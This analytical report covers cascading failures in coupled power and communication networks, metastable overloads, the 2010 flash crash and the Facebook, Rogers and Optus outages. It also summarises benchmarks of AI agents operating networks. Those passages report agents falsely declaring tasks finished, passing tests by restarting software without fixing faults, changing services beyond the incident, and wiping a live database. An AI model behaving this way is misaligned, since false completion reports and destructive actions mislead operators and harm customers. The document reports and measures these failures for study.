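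Telecoms problems began at 06:31, three hours after the collapse, when the control centre in Rome stopped receiving data from the Florence area and northern Rome. It lost data from Naples and Palermo at 08:50. The Naples data came back at about noon, and the rest at 13:17. Staff had to go to important substations and operate the equipment there on instructions from Rome. UCTE judged that the first loss of data didn't greatly affect the restoration time, but that the second made it harder to coordinate the work in the south. The last customers got their power back after more than 18 hours.

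The Italian blackout gives modest support to the claim that lost communications slow repairs, but it doesn't support the back-and-forth cascade it is supposed to illustrate. Losing communications had a modest effect partly because crews could carry out the first steps of Italy's restoration plan without them.

The model's mathematics also fits Italy's grid badly. Rosato and colleagues' map of the grid has 310 nodes and 361 lines, or about 2.3 connections per node. According to the formula for random networks, two coupled networks that sparse would fall apart before anything had failed, so engineers evidently don't connect power stations at random.

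Other investigators pointed to causes that a map of nodes would leave out. The Swiss Federal Office of Energy (2003), in *SFOE report underscores need for binding electricity trading regulations throughout Europe*, blamed an unresolved conflict between trading interests and the safe operation of the grid. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found that the blackouts it studied shared a pattern, in which a trivial event, such as contact with a tree, combined with problems that happened to be present.

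An earlier failure shows how much the state of the grid matters. In May 1993, a cascade of line failures also separated most of the Italian grid from the rest of Europe, leaving it 4,100 megawatts short. Automatic systems disconnected pumps and some customers, and the grid stabilised. In 2003 the shortfall was about 6,600 megawatts, the voltage had already collapsed in parts of the north, and similar measures weren't enough. In the branching model, λ was higher in 2003, although much of the equipment was presumably the same.

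### When connections help

When a power line fails, its load moves at once to other lines, some of them hundreds of miles away, and may overload them. A communication network can help stop this by letting a control centre see the overload in time to order a reduction in load. Buldyrev and colleagues' model leaves out this benefit.

*Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) models failures in a power grid linked to a communication network. A revised version appeared in *Scientific Reports* in 2017. Korkali and colleagues used a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes and calculated how power would flow after each failure. For the communication network, they copied the grid's layout and randomly changed 10 per cent of the connections. They linked a share of the power nodes to their communication partners,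 varied that share from none to all, and removed 5 per cent of nodes at random. They ran 1,000 simulations for each setting.

In the versions with realistic power flow, a control centre collects measurements every simulated minute and calculates the smallest cuts in supply and demand that would relieve the overloaded lines. It can monitor and control only the nodes it is connected to. The versions differ in what happens when something fails.

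| Model | When power fails at a node | When communications fail at a node | Effect of more coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple coupled model, after Buldyrev and colleagues | Its communication partner fails at once | Its power partner fails at once | More fragile |
| "Ideal" smart grid | Communications keep working on batteries | Does not arise | More robust |
| "Non-ideal" smart grid | Communications may fail, depending on how much power is lost | The control centre loses sight of the node, but power still flows | More robust |
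| "Vulnerable" smart grid | As in the non-ideal version | Power supply and demand at the node fail at once | More fragile |

Realistic power flow alone therefore doesn't reverse the answer, since the vulnerable version includes it too. The answer depends mainly on whether losing communications immediately stops the service that uses them. If it does, each new connection adds another way to fail, but if the service can keep running without instructions, the connection mostly helps. Korkali and colleagues call the vulnerable version extreme and unrealistic for power grids, because designers try to prevent failures in one network from spreading to the other. Even in that version, more coupling only slightly increased the average amount of power lost.

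The same question applies to services other than electricity. A shop's card terminal resembles the vulnerable version if it refuses every payment when it loses its connection, and the non-ideal one if it accepts small payments and sends them to the bank later. As firms move more of their software to distant data centres, more of their equipment may stop working when it loses its connection, which would make Buldyrev and colleagues' pessimism more relevant than it was for Italy's power stations.

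Korkali and colleagues also assume that the control centre always makes the best decision its measurements allow. Their result is therefore evidence that good control over a robust communication network reduces cascades, but it doesn't show what happens when the controller makes mistakes. An AI controller that misreads the measurements could use the same connections to send harmful commands to the whole grid.

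*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) uses a version of the branching model in which power grids can pass excess load to one another. It finds that an intermediate number of connections works best. A few connections reduce a grid's largest cascades because its neighbours can absorb some of the load. Too many make large cascades more frequent, because the neighbours can pass on their own excess load more easily and every new connection adds load to the whole system. Korkali and colleagues, by contrast, found that either no coupling or full coupling was best in each of their models. A network planner therefore can't take a general rule about connections from this literature and has to consider what each connection would carry during a failure.

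### Overloads that keep themselves going

In a metastable failure, a temporary shock overloads a system, and the system's reaction creates enough extra work to keep it overloaded after the shock has passed. Bronson and colleagues named this pattern in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), using simplified examples from Facebook. Engineers already knew particular cases as "retry storms" or "death spirals". Brooker (2021) questioned in a blog post how new the idea was.

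Retries are the most common cause. In an example from a talk by Huang (2022), a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. A fault cuts its capacity to 600. The queue grows until requests time out and users' software resends them, which doubles the load to 1,400. Engineers then repair the fault and restore the capacity to 1,000, but the load is still 1,400, so requests keep timing out and being resent. The service runs at full capacity, but mostly processes requests that have already timed out. If the original load had been below 500, the service would have recovered after the repair without further intervention, because even the doubled load would have been below 1,000.

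Retries multiply when services call one another in a chain. For example, a bank's phone app may call the bank's server, which calls a login service, which calls a database that has stopped responding. If each of the three callers retries three times after its first attempt fails, the server makes four attempts for each of the app's four, and the login service makes four for each of the server's. One tap on the screen can therefore send up to 64 requests to the database (4 × 4 × 4), and 10,000 customers tapping once can send 640,000. If only the app retried, they would send 40,000.

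An overload can also start without retries. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a database that can answer 300 requests a second. Adding a cache, which stores recent answers and handles 90 per cent of requests, lets the service accept 3,000 a second. If the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 go to the database, ten times what it can handle. The cache can't refill until the database answers, and the database is too busy to answer. Operators knowingly run their systems in this vulnerable condition because the cache saves money every day until it fails.

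Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 failures that were, or plausibly were, metastable. They include at least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in a decade. Retries sustained more than half of the 21. Outages of four to ten hours were the most common, but some lasted much longer. In 2011, a change to Amazon's network configuration set off retries that helped keep services down for almost 67 hours. Companies usually publish reports only on severe incidents, so the sample probably leaves out most metastable failures that engineers fixed within minutes.

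Bronson and colleagues regard the loop that sustains the overload, rather than the event that triggered it, as the root cause, because many different triggers can start the same loop. If they are right, a company that breaks the loop protects itself against mistakes by both AI agents and technicians, without having to predict which will make the next one.

Engineers have three standard ways to break the cycle of retries. With back-off, software waits longer after each failed attempt, perhaps one second, then two, then four, with some random variation so that thousands of phones don't all retry at once. This works well in a short outage, but in a long one new customers keep arriving and adding their own retries, so the total number of retries also needs a limit. If software may send only one retry for every ten original requests, Huang's load of 700 rises to no more than 770, and the service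 recovers once its capacity returns.

Load shedding is when an overloaded service immediately refuses some requests so that it can answer the rest. Engineers used it in over 55 per cent of Huang and colleagues' cases. They have to choose carefully which requests to refuse. Lexmond (2023), in a talk for engineers, recommends exempting health checks, the short messages that test whether a server is working. If a busy server refuses those, the system that distributes traffic may treat it as failed and send its share to the other servers, which are probably just as busy. A telephone network would similarly need to refuse ordinary calls before emergency ones.

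A circuit breaker is software on the caller's side that stops calling a service for a while after a set number of failures. It then lets a single request through as a test, and resumes normal calls if that succeeds. This gives the service time to recover, but it can turn a partial failure into a total one. If one of a bank's ten databases is down, a badly tuned breaker may respond to the errors by cutting off the other nine too.

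All three remedies are cheap compared with a second fibre route, but it is hard to know where they are missing. According to *Dealing with Metastability*, a 2025 university lecture, finding out whether a system is vulnerable still takes a lot of manual analysis. Researchers are trying to automate some of it. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory with simulations to predict when a service is at risk. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) sketches a simpler model that predicts whether a system has any metastable states.

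### Where AI enters the models

None of these models includes an AI agent that can be wrong, and neither Darius and colleagues nor Sienicki and Sienicki fit a model to data. But AI could change four quantities in the existing models, and researchers could measure each one.

The trigger rate is the number of initial faults per year. Engineers' errors and undetected bugs accounted for about 45 per cent of triggers in the cases Huang and colleagues studied, and AI that writes code or changes settings would affect these triggers. However, the researchers selected only metastable failures, so this figure doesn't show how often changes cause faults. To compare AI with people, an operator needs the number of faults per thousand changes made by each, including successful changes in the total.

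An operator can estimate λ from its own records. In the branching model, λ is the share of all failures that were triggered by other failures. If a company records 200 failures in a year and 150 of them began independently, λ is 0.25. The operator has to judge which failures caused which, and could mistake failures with a common cause for a cascade. The estimate is also least reliable when λ is near 1, which is when it matters most, because it then depends on rare large cascades that may not have happened yet. None of the studies above estimates λ separately for faults that AI started.

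Reaction time is easier to measure, and AI could help a lot by shortening it. In Italy, the operators had about 15 minutes to relieve the second line, and 24 minutes after the first failure it was still overloaded. A controller given the limit and permission to stop the pumps could have acted in the first minute. Once the second line had failed, only 12 seconds remained, too few for a telephone call. Huang and colleagues find that whether a vulnerable system tips into a metastable failure depends partly on how long the trigger lasts, so a quick repair can prevent the outage. Ordinary automation could provide much of this speed without AI, and either kind of controller would carry out a wrong decision just as quickly.

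The last quantity is how often controllers react in the same way at the same time. In one of Darius and colleagues' scenarios, AI agents that trade electricity imitate one another and make the market unstable. Something similar could happen to network traffic. Suppose a link becomes congested and a hundred AI controllers each consider moving one unit of traffic to a spare route with room for twenty. If they act one after another and check the route each time, twenty move and the rest stay. If they run the same model on the same data and act together, all hundred move and overload the spare route. Using different models wouldn't fully solve the problem, because in another of the scenarios dissimilar agents make the market chaotic. Random delays, like those used in back-off, would probably help in the traffic example. Engineers could measure how often controllers react alike by giving many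 of them the same alarm and recording how many make the same move within a second.

AI agents may also add to the load as users of a network. If a customer's AI agent operates the banking app and makes four attempts of its own, the 64 database requests become 256. An agent may also respond to an error by trying the task another way, perhaps through a different page or service. The bank's software could count these attempts as new requests, so a limit on retries might not block them, but a limit on all requests from one customer would. The bank could test this limit by taking a copy of the database offline and letting a few hundred agents try to log in.

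## Experiments with AI agents that run networks

Researchers have tested AI agents on copies of networks thousands of times. Most of these experiments test one agent at a time on virtual equipment. All of them measure how often the agent completes its task, and the more useful ones also measure how often it makes the network worse.

### The first tests

In 2025, researchers released AIOpsLab and ITBench, which gave agents faults to fix in running cloud software, and NetPress (later renamed NetArena), which set them networking tasks. Agents could pass some of these tests without much skill. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a later test of the same kind, points out that in AIOpsLab and ITBench an agent could find and switch off the program causing the fault. In 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems, a script that kept restarting the software could clear the alarm without fixing anything.

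In December 2025, *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* added 640 emulated network incidents. Every incident contained a real fault, so they didn't test whether an agent could correctly report that nothing was wrong.

### Configuring and repairing routers

*NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 480 tasks, using emulated routers that accept a real manufacturer's commands. A typical task is to set a preferred route for traffic to certain addresses. The agent has 20 turns, in which it can read or change settings, run diagnostic commands, wait, or declare the job finished. Hidden tests then check how traffic actually flows. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best model, passed 85 per cent of the tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small model that a company could run on its own machines, passed fewer than 10 per cent.

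When DeepSeek-V4-Pro reported that a job was finished, it was wrong roughly one time in 23, while the mid-sized Qwen3-32B was wrong more than half the time. A false report of completion is worse for an operator than an agent that gives up, because nobody goes back to check a job that looks complete.

An agent could also pass while cutting off a part of the network that the task didn't mention, because the tests checked for unwanted effects only where the task expressly forbade them. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pass rate fell to 74 per cent with its "thinking" mode on, partly because in 8 per cent of runs it declared the job finished without attempting any changes.

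Agents do much worse at repairing a large network that somebody else has misconfigured. In *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026) built 231 broken networks with 20 to 754 nodes and up to eight faults each. Each network had a list of rules, for example that a certain router must be able to reach a certain address. Nine models each made one repair attempt without tools, and a program called Batfish checked which rules held before and after.

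The scores are percentages of all the rules that either the original fault or the attempted repair broke. Suppose a fault breaks 90 rules, and the model restores 60 of them but breaks 10 others. The total is then 100 rules, of which the model restored 60 per cent and broke 10 per cent.

| Model | Rules restored (%) | Rules newly broken (%) | Networks fully repaired (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.8 | 8.6 | 25.5 |
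| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.2 | 13.9 | 18.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 44.2 | 3.5 | 24.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 33.9 | 12.8 | 16.9 |

A company that chose its model by the number of full repairs would pick GPT-5.2. It made about one more full repair in a hundred than Claude 4.5 Opus, but did more than twice as much new damage. The small open model GPT-OSS-20B newly broke only 2.0 per cent of rules but restored only 1.7 per cent, so on average it did slightly more harm than good.

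Tools make agents much safer. *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* (Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) used the same 231 networks but let the models look up files and edit them step by step. GPT-5 mini newly broke 4.4 per cent of rules, down from 12.8 per cent in the single-attempt test. When it could also run Batfish on its draft repairs, that share fell to 1.3 per cent. The share of rules it restored also fell, from 45 to 41 per cent, apparently because the model became more cautious.

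This is some of the best evidence that AI repair can be made safe, but the checker had the advantage of testing drafts against the same complete list of rules that the researchers used for scoring. A phone company's list will have gaps, and a checker can't protect connections that are missing from it.

### From symptom to repair

Clark and colleagues tested agents on 90 problems in live cloud software with simulated customers. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, using the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, correctly diagnosed and repaired 61 per cent of the problems. When the researchers added brief, harmless disturbances such as dropped messages, the figure fell to 54 per cent.

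One problem involves an online shop made up of about twenty small programs. The researchers delete a setting that the front end, the program that handles customers' page requests, needs in order to contact the others. Stratus, an agent designed for repairing outages, then goes wrong as follows:

1. It looks around. Agents in this test typically ran 19 to 28 read-only commands before changing anything.
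2. It notices that a different program has a low memory limit. This looks like a fault, but it has nothing to do with the failing requests.
3. It submits the memory limit as its diagnosis, without ever having inspected the front end.
4. It raises the limit. The command works, and the shop stays broken.

The mistake happens at the third step, when the agent stops looking once it has found a plausible explanation. Claude Code failed on the same problem by blaming the shop's monitoring software. Clark and colleagues saw this habit in every agent they tested. In another problem, they gave a database an invalid password. Agents often blamed a lack of memory, even after seeing the database accept a basic connection and refuse the login. In one run, the agent mentioned the password command several times as a possible cause and still settled on memory, so more monitoring data wouldn't have helped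 it.

The test also includes metastable failures, which are overloads that sustain themselves. Agents usually found the faulty software setting that set off the overload, but none worked out how it combined with a limit on the system's capacity. In one run, the real cause was a setting that made programs clear their memory too often. The agent saw a delay of about 300 milliseconds between two programs and concluded that a network rule was delaying messages by 150 milliseconds in each direction, but no such rule existed. In a real company, that diagnosis might have sent network engineers to examine a healthy link during an outage.

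Agents fixed between 22 and 62 per cent of the problems they had misdiagnosed. Sometimes a familiar remedy happened to work, and sometimes the agent saw that the fault persisted and tried something else. An operator therefore can't assume that an agent's explanation is right just because the repair worked.

### Sixty faults in ninety minutes

Real faults overlap, especially in a cascade. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduced about sixty faults over an hour, at a rising rate, and continued the test for another half-hour. On average, about six faults were active at once. Every two minutes, each agent received the alarms so far and had 110 seconds to act. The best agent scored 41.3 out of 100, mostly for grouping alarms and locating faults, and no agent repaired more than 2.4 per cent of the faults in time. A fixed table of rules without AI ("if requests fail, go back to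 the previous version") came second.

Tian and colleagues also ran the same faults with nobody responding. Six of the 18 combinations of agent and model left customers with more failed or slow requests than doing nothing. Some of this is chance. One agent, ORBIT, never changed anything, yet customers had 7 per cent fewer failed or slow requests in one set of its runs and 1 per cent fewer in the other. Two of the six harmful results are smaller than that 7 per cent difference. The other four were increases of 24 to 50 per cent, but one of those agents made only five changes in three runs. Either a few changes did a lot of harm, or chance can shift the results by more than it did in ORBIT's runs. All four of these agents used Kimi K2.5, and the same agents did better than no action when they used GPT-5.6 Luna.

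The test is harsh because each fault disappears by itself after four to twelve minutes, and typical successful repairs took seven to thirteen. Claude Code once identified the right program but tried two useless changes and a third that a safety filter blocked. It reached the correct remedy, going back to the previous version, two minutes before the fault expired, which was too late to count. One simple agent repaired half the faults in a test with five, which stayed until somebody fixed them. It repaired 18 per cent in a test with ten and 0.6 per cent in the full test. The shorter tests differed in other ways too, so the number of faults may not explain the whole decline. Tian and colleagues also chose cheap models, and stronger ones may do better.

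### Faults that don't exist

An agent can cause an outage by repairing a healthy network. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents on emulated networks, giving them trouble tickets, the written complaints sent to a help desk. The agents did well when the ticket described a real fault, even if it blamed the wrong device. In 72 scenarios, the network was healthy and the ticket was mistaken. One agent, SADE, diagnosed a fault in 24 per cent of these networks, and Claude Code did so in 11 per cent. In those cases, they kept probing until they found a harmless oddity to blame.

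Confident but false tickets did little extra damage if they contained details that the agent could check, such as an address. Vague tickets were the most harmful, and the wording alone changed accuracy by up to 14.5 percentage points. During a communications failure, people are likely to send vague reports because they can't see what has failed. Tseng and colleagues scored only the diagnoses, so their figures don't show how often an agent would then have changed a healthy router. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) covers that next step in office work. In one of its scenarios, notes falsely accuse an agent of double-booking an event, and the agent can respond by deleting a valid reminder and announcing a false cancellation.

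### Rebuilding real accidents

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) recreated 96 reported incidents involving AI agents, each in two versions that differed only in the supposed cause. In one of these incidents, in July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database. In both versions, the agent had to fix a bug, which normally involves running the software's routine tests. The tests used the live database in the first version and a temporary one in the second. Current models wiped the live data in about half of the sessions with the first version and in none of the 15 sessions with the second.

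Across all the incidents, five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek repeated the original mistake in 18 to 33 per cent of sessions, but in at most 1 per cent when the researchers had removed the hazard. These rates are good evidence about causes, but they aren't accident rates for ordinary work, because Wang and colleagues picked situations in which an agent had already failed. Of the 72 incidents that did real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker. In those 62, the agent did what its task required and missed an ordinary hazard, often a resource it didn't know was shared. A network agent would make the same kind of mistake if it withdrew a "spare" link that carried the company's own management traffic.

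A warning that named the hazard and its consequence reduced the harm for all five models, to 2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the harm remained when the models instead received a note of the same length on another subject. So the models can act on a warning, but whoever writes it has to know about the hazard.

### Why a second AI is a weak check

A second AI might catch a hazard that the first one misses, but it helps less if the two tend to make the same mistakes. Researchers measure this tendency as a correlation, which is 0 if the models' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together.

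Suppose an AI gets 100 of 1,000 network changes wrong, and a second AI with the same error rate reviews them. If their errors are unrelated, the reviewer misses 10 of the 100 bad changes. If the correlation is 0.68, it misses about 71:

chance that the reviewer is also wrong = 0.1 + 0.68 × (1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.71

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often copies of the same model missed the same forecasting questions, and found a correlation of 0.68. At that correlation, ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

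Using another company's model as the reviewer may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger and more accurate models tended to share errors even when different companies had built them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It suggested overlapping training data and similar training methods as possible reasons.

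That second range probably overstates the problem, because the study measured the gap between each forecast and what happened. Two models that knew nothing and answered "50 per cent" to every question would have a correlation of 1, though neither had copied the other's mistakes. Some of the models may also have seen some of the answers in training, which would be another reason for them to agree. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues that any such measurement depends on what the researcher counts as independence and on which models and questions they use. All of these figures come from questions with short answers, so they may not apply to reviewing router commands.

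Still, the direction is clear enough to guide a company's spending. A checker such as Batfish calculates where traffic will go, so it is unlikely to miss the same errors as a language model. It will fail for other reasons, such as an incomplete list of rules.

### Groups of agents

Groups don't automatically do better than single agents. In the prediction-market experiment, ten honest agents trading with one another were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for one agent working alone, a difference well within the margin of error.

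Agents that share a resource have a harder problem, since each can ruin it for the rest. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, simulated villages in which five agents lived off a common resource such as a fishing lake. Each month the agents chose how much to take and then discussed it. If they took too much, the stock collapsed and the simulation ended. Even the best model kept the stock going in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. When the researchers removed the discussion, the agents overused the resource more. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may cooperate better, but the comparison suggests that groups of agents, like groups of people, manage a shared resource worse when they can't talk.

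An unreliable channel can be worse than a missing one, because some agents may act on an agreement that others never received. Suppose two agents see that a link is carrying 20 units too much traffic, and one sends a message offering to move 20 units to a spare route that has room for exactly 20. The message is lost, so both agents move 20 units and overload the spare route. If each agent instead waits for confirmation before acting, neither moves any traffic when the channel is broken, and the first link stays overloaded.

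More intelligent agents would face the same problem. Computer scientists have known since the 1970s that no exchange of messages over an unreliable link can make both sides certain that they agree, a result called the two generals problem. The practical remedy is to decide in advance what each agent does when it receives no messages. For example, a rule could let only the first agent move traffic in that case.

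### The flash crash of 2010

The best-documented case of automated systems reacting badly to one another outside the laboratory is from finance. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell suddenly, leaving it briefly almost 1,000 points (about 9 per cent) down on the day, then recovered most of that sudden fall within minutes. The US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed the events in a joint report that September.

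At 2:32 in the afternoon, New York time, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts that track the US stock market, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Fast automated traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. This reselling raised trading volume, so the program sold faster. If reselling doubles volume from 100,000 contracts a minute to 200,000, a program following a 9 per cent rule increases its sales from 9,000 to 18,000, even with no new buyers.

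At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. Some shares kept falling for a few more minutes, and a few sold for a penny, but most were back near their earlier prices by three o'clock.

The exchange disputed the regulators' account that the selling program was to blame, and in 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulation that they said had contributed to the crash. Whatever started the fall, the traders' programs made it worse by responding to one another, which did not require modern AI.

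The selling program's mistake resembles a retry storm, in which a server treats repeated requests as new demand. In both cases, each machine follows a sensible rule and adds to the signal the others respond to. Both also happen too fast for a person to step in.

But markets are easier to stop than networks. Every trade in those contracts went through one exchange, which could halt them all at once. The internet has no equivalent, and nobody can suspend emergency calls for five seconds while the network settles. Market damage is also easier to reverse. Prices can rebound as soon as buyers return, and exchanges later cancelled many of the most absurd trades, whereas a deleted route stays deleted until someone restores it. Perhaps most important, traders could still see prices and send orders throughout the crash, while controllers in a network failure may lose the messages they need to recover.

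A phone company owns all its agents and can limit them together, which is one advantage networks have over the 2010 market, where the traders were competitors.

### What simulated networks leave out

Detecting rare failures would take far more test runs than anyone has done. Wang and colleagues calculate that if an agent does no harm in 30 sessions, its true rate of harm could still be as high as 11 per cent. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 harmless runs, and an agent that makes 1,000 changes a day would make that many changes in a month. The runs would also have to include the unusual combinations of faults that make the worst outages so bad, and researchers can only test the combinations they think of.

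An agent's permissions are more clearly defined in a test than on a company's network. Tian and colleagues gave their agents 19 tools and used a filter to block dangerous commands. None of the agents tried a forbidden operation, but between 22 and 35 per cent of one agent's changes affected services unrelated to the incident it was working on. On a real network, an agent may have an engineer's password, along with access that nobody remembers granting.

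Most of these experiments don't include human supervisors. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the models did no harm when the user had to confirm their actions, but this safeguard only works if the user reads what they are confirming. Thapa and colleagues point out that researchers usually test AI in controlled, offline settings, while real control rooms have old equipment, time pressure and alarm fatigue. Agents may add to that fatigue. As faults accumulated in SRE-Marathon, one agent went from filing about 4 incident reports every two minutes to filing about 35, a rate that would send a supervisor more than 1,000 an hour.

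The agents also kept their own connections. Tian and colleagues ran Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, outside the system they were repairing, so a fault in that system couldn't cut them off from the AI models they depended on. Asadli and colleagues' agents edited copies of configuration files and could undo a bad edit no matter how many simulated routers it had disconnected. These experiments measure how often agents cause or worsen faults, but can't measure how much longer a repair takes when the fault has cut off whoever is trying to fix it.

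## Past outages in which lost communications made a fault worse

Engineers have often had to repair networks whose failure also cut off their own communications. Official inquiries and operators' reports describe some of these repairs hour by hour. People or ordinary software, rather than AI, caused the outages below, but they are evidence of how networks spread a fault and delay its repair, whatever the cause.

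### A silence that looked like an attack

On 24 November 1961, a single AT&T switch in Colorado cut off the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled US nuclear bombers, from NORAD, the air defence command, and from the radar sites that would have detected Soviet missiles. The lines were supposedly independent, so when they all went down together, SAC had to assume a nuclear first strike, according to *Threatening Coincidence*, a short account from the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung.

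The fault was minor, and the danger came from the belief that the lines were separate. Suppose an officer thinks that each of three lines fails independently on one night in a hundred, and that the Soviet Union attacks on one night in 100,000. All three lines would fail by chance on one night in a million, so when they go dead together, an attack is ten times as likely as an accident. If the officer knows that all three run through one relay station, which fails on one night in a thousand, an accident is a hundred times as likely as an attack.

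Recent events also made an attack seem more plausible. Disaster-Wise (2014), a blog that lists nuclear alerts, reports that a group of radicals had dynamited three microwave towers in Idaho and Montana six months earlier. The bombings briefly worried SAC, because most analysts expected a Soviet first strike to begin with sabotage.

The scare ended when an airborne US bomber contacted one of the radar sites directly. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung says only this contact averted a response, which is hard to prove because SAC might have waited for other evidence anyway. Accounts also differ on details. Disaster-Wise blames a telephone technician's error at a microwave link near Colorado Springs. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung counts three radar sites, although the British one didn't open until 1963. The case is therefore reasonable evidence that supposedly separate lines can share a weak point, though it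 is a poor guide to how close the world came to war.

### Facebook, October 2021

On 4 October 2021, Facebook ran a command to measure spare capacity on its backbone, the network that joins its data centres, and the command disconnected them. A program that checks such commands should have blocked it but had a bug.

A safeguard then made the failure worse. Facebook's smaller sites around the world answer DNS queries. If one of them loses contact with the data centres, it stops advertising its DNS servers to the rest of the internet, so that users' queries go to a healthier site. When the whole backbone failed, every site stopped advertising at once, and nobody could find Facebook's servers even though they were still running.

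The loss of DNS also broke many of the tools that engineers used to investigate outages. Engineers who travelled to the data centres then had to get through strict physical security, and the routers were hard to modify even with physical access, because Facebook had designed them to resist intruders. The company argued that better day-to-day security justified these obstacles.

Restoring service was also risky, because power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts and a sudden return of traffic could have caused new crashes. Facebook had practised for this in "storm" drills, in which it deliberately took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, but it had never run a drill for a backbone failure. Services came back without another major failure.

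The outage lasted about six hours and affected some 3 billion users, according to *Learning from Facebook's Mistakes* by APNIC Labs, which was somewhat sceptical of the user count because it came from Facebook's own publicity. Facebook didn't publish how much of that time its engineers spent travelling and getting into the buildings. Outside experts told Communications of the ACM that the bug in the checking program was not the main contributor to the outage. That seems right for the duration, at least, because although the outage wouldn't have happened that day without the bug, the bug doesn't explain why undoing one command took six hours.

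### Rogers, July 2022

In the best-documented case, Rogers, one of Canada's largest phone and internet companies, lost its entire network on 8 July 2022, cutting off more than 12 million customers. The telecoms regulator, the CRTC, commissioned an independent review, Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024).

At 4:43 a.m., Rogers staff deleted a filter while tidying up the settings of some routers. The filter had limited how much routing information these routers passed to the core routers, which carried traffic for the whole company. Without it, the core routers received far more routes than their memory could hold. They began to fail within two minutes, and by 4:58 they could no longer process traffic. A limit on the number of routes each core router accepted could have prevented the outage, but Rogers hadn't set one.

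The deletion belonged to the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. Rogers had rated the upgrade as high risk at the start, but its risk-assessment algorithm lowered the rating after earlier phases succeeded. It rated the sixth phase as low risk, so staff didn't have to test the change in a laboratory or get senior approval. But the earlier phases had involved different changes, so their success was little evidence that deleting this filter was safe. A company could make the same mistake with an AI agent if it relaxed its checks after a hundred good changes and the agent then tried a new kind of change.

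Rogers had a separate management network for reaching its equipment, but it ran over the same core. The network operations centre, from which staff monitor and control the system, had no backup link from another company. Employees used Rogers phones and Rogers home internet, so managers had trouble even calling a meeting. Staff took just over two hours to reach the operations centre. Nearly five hours after the trigger, Rogers began sending other companies' SIM cards to its remote sites so technicians could talk to one another.

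At first, nobody could read the error logs on the failed routers. Rogers had also made several changes that night and began by reversing the wrong one. Technicians concentrated on the crashed core routers rather than the other routers that were flooding them. They took about 14 hours to find the cause. Full recovery took 26 hours and 17 minutes from the deletion, partly because Rogers reconnected phones gradually to avoid overloading the system that registers them.

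Even with an instant diagnosis, the outage would still have lasted about 12 hours. Lost communications can therefore account for at most about half of the total, unless they also slowed the later work. Their share is probably smaller, because the confusion over which change to reverse would have caused some delay even with perfect access.

At six in the morning, Rogers' chief technology officer warned counterparts at rivals Bell and Telus of possible cyberattacks. As at SAC in 1961, the silence of a whole network looked like the result of an attack.

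The outage also disrupted services that depended on Rogers, including Interac, which runs much of Canada's electronic payment system, and some hospitals, transport services and energy companies. Many customers couldn't reach 9-1-1, the emergency number. Rogers' radio masts stayed on the air while its core network was down, so most phones didn't switch to a rival's network. Removing the SIM card could have helped some callers switch, but Rogers didn't tell its customers this. Rogers took almost four hours to notify the companies that run the 9-1-1 network. The company that distributes Canada's emergency alerts learned of the outage from news reports and personal experience, and had to contact Rogers itself. The published review blacks out the share of 9-1-1 calls that got through.

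### Optus, September 2025

Australia's Optus outage was much smaller but deadlier. It began with a routine upgrade of a firewall, a device that filters traffic, at an exchange in South Australia. Shortly after midnight on 18 September 2025, engineers at Nokia, Optus' contractor, locked a gateway that phones connected through without first diverting its traffic. The network soon rerouted ordinary calls, but it failed to reroute most calls to Triple Zero, the emergency number.

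Kerry Schott led an independent review for the Optus board. According to a summary of it published by TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society, only 150 of 605 attempts to reach Triple Zero during the outage connected, 84 by another path through Optus and 66 through another company's network. Michael West Media's *'Mistakes, gaps' during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* (2025) reported that two deaths were related to failed calls.

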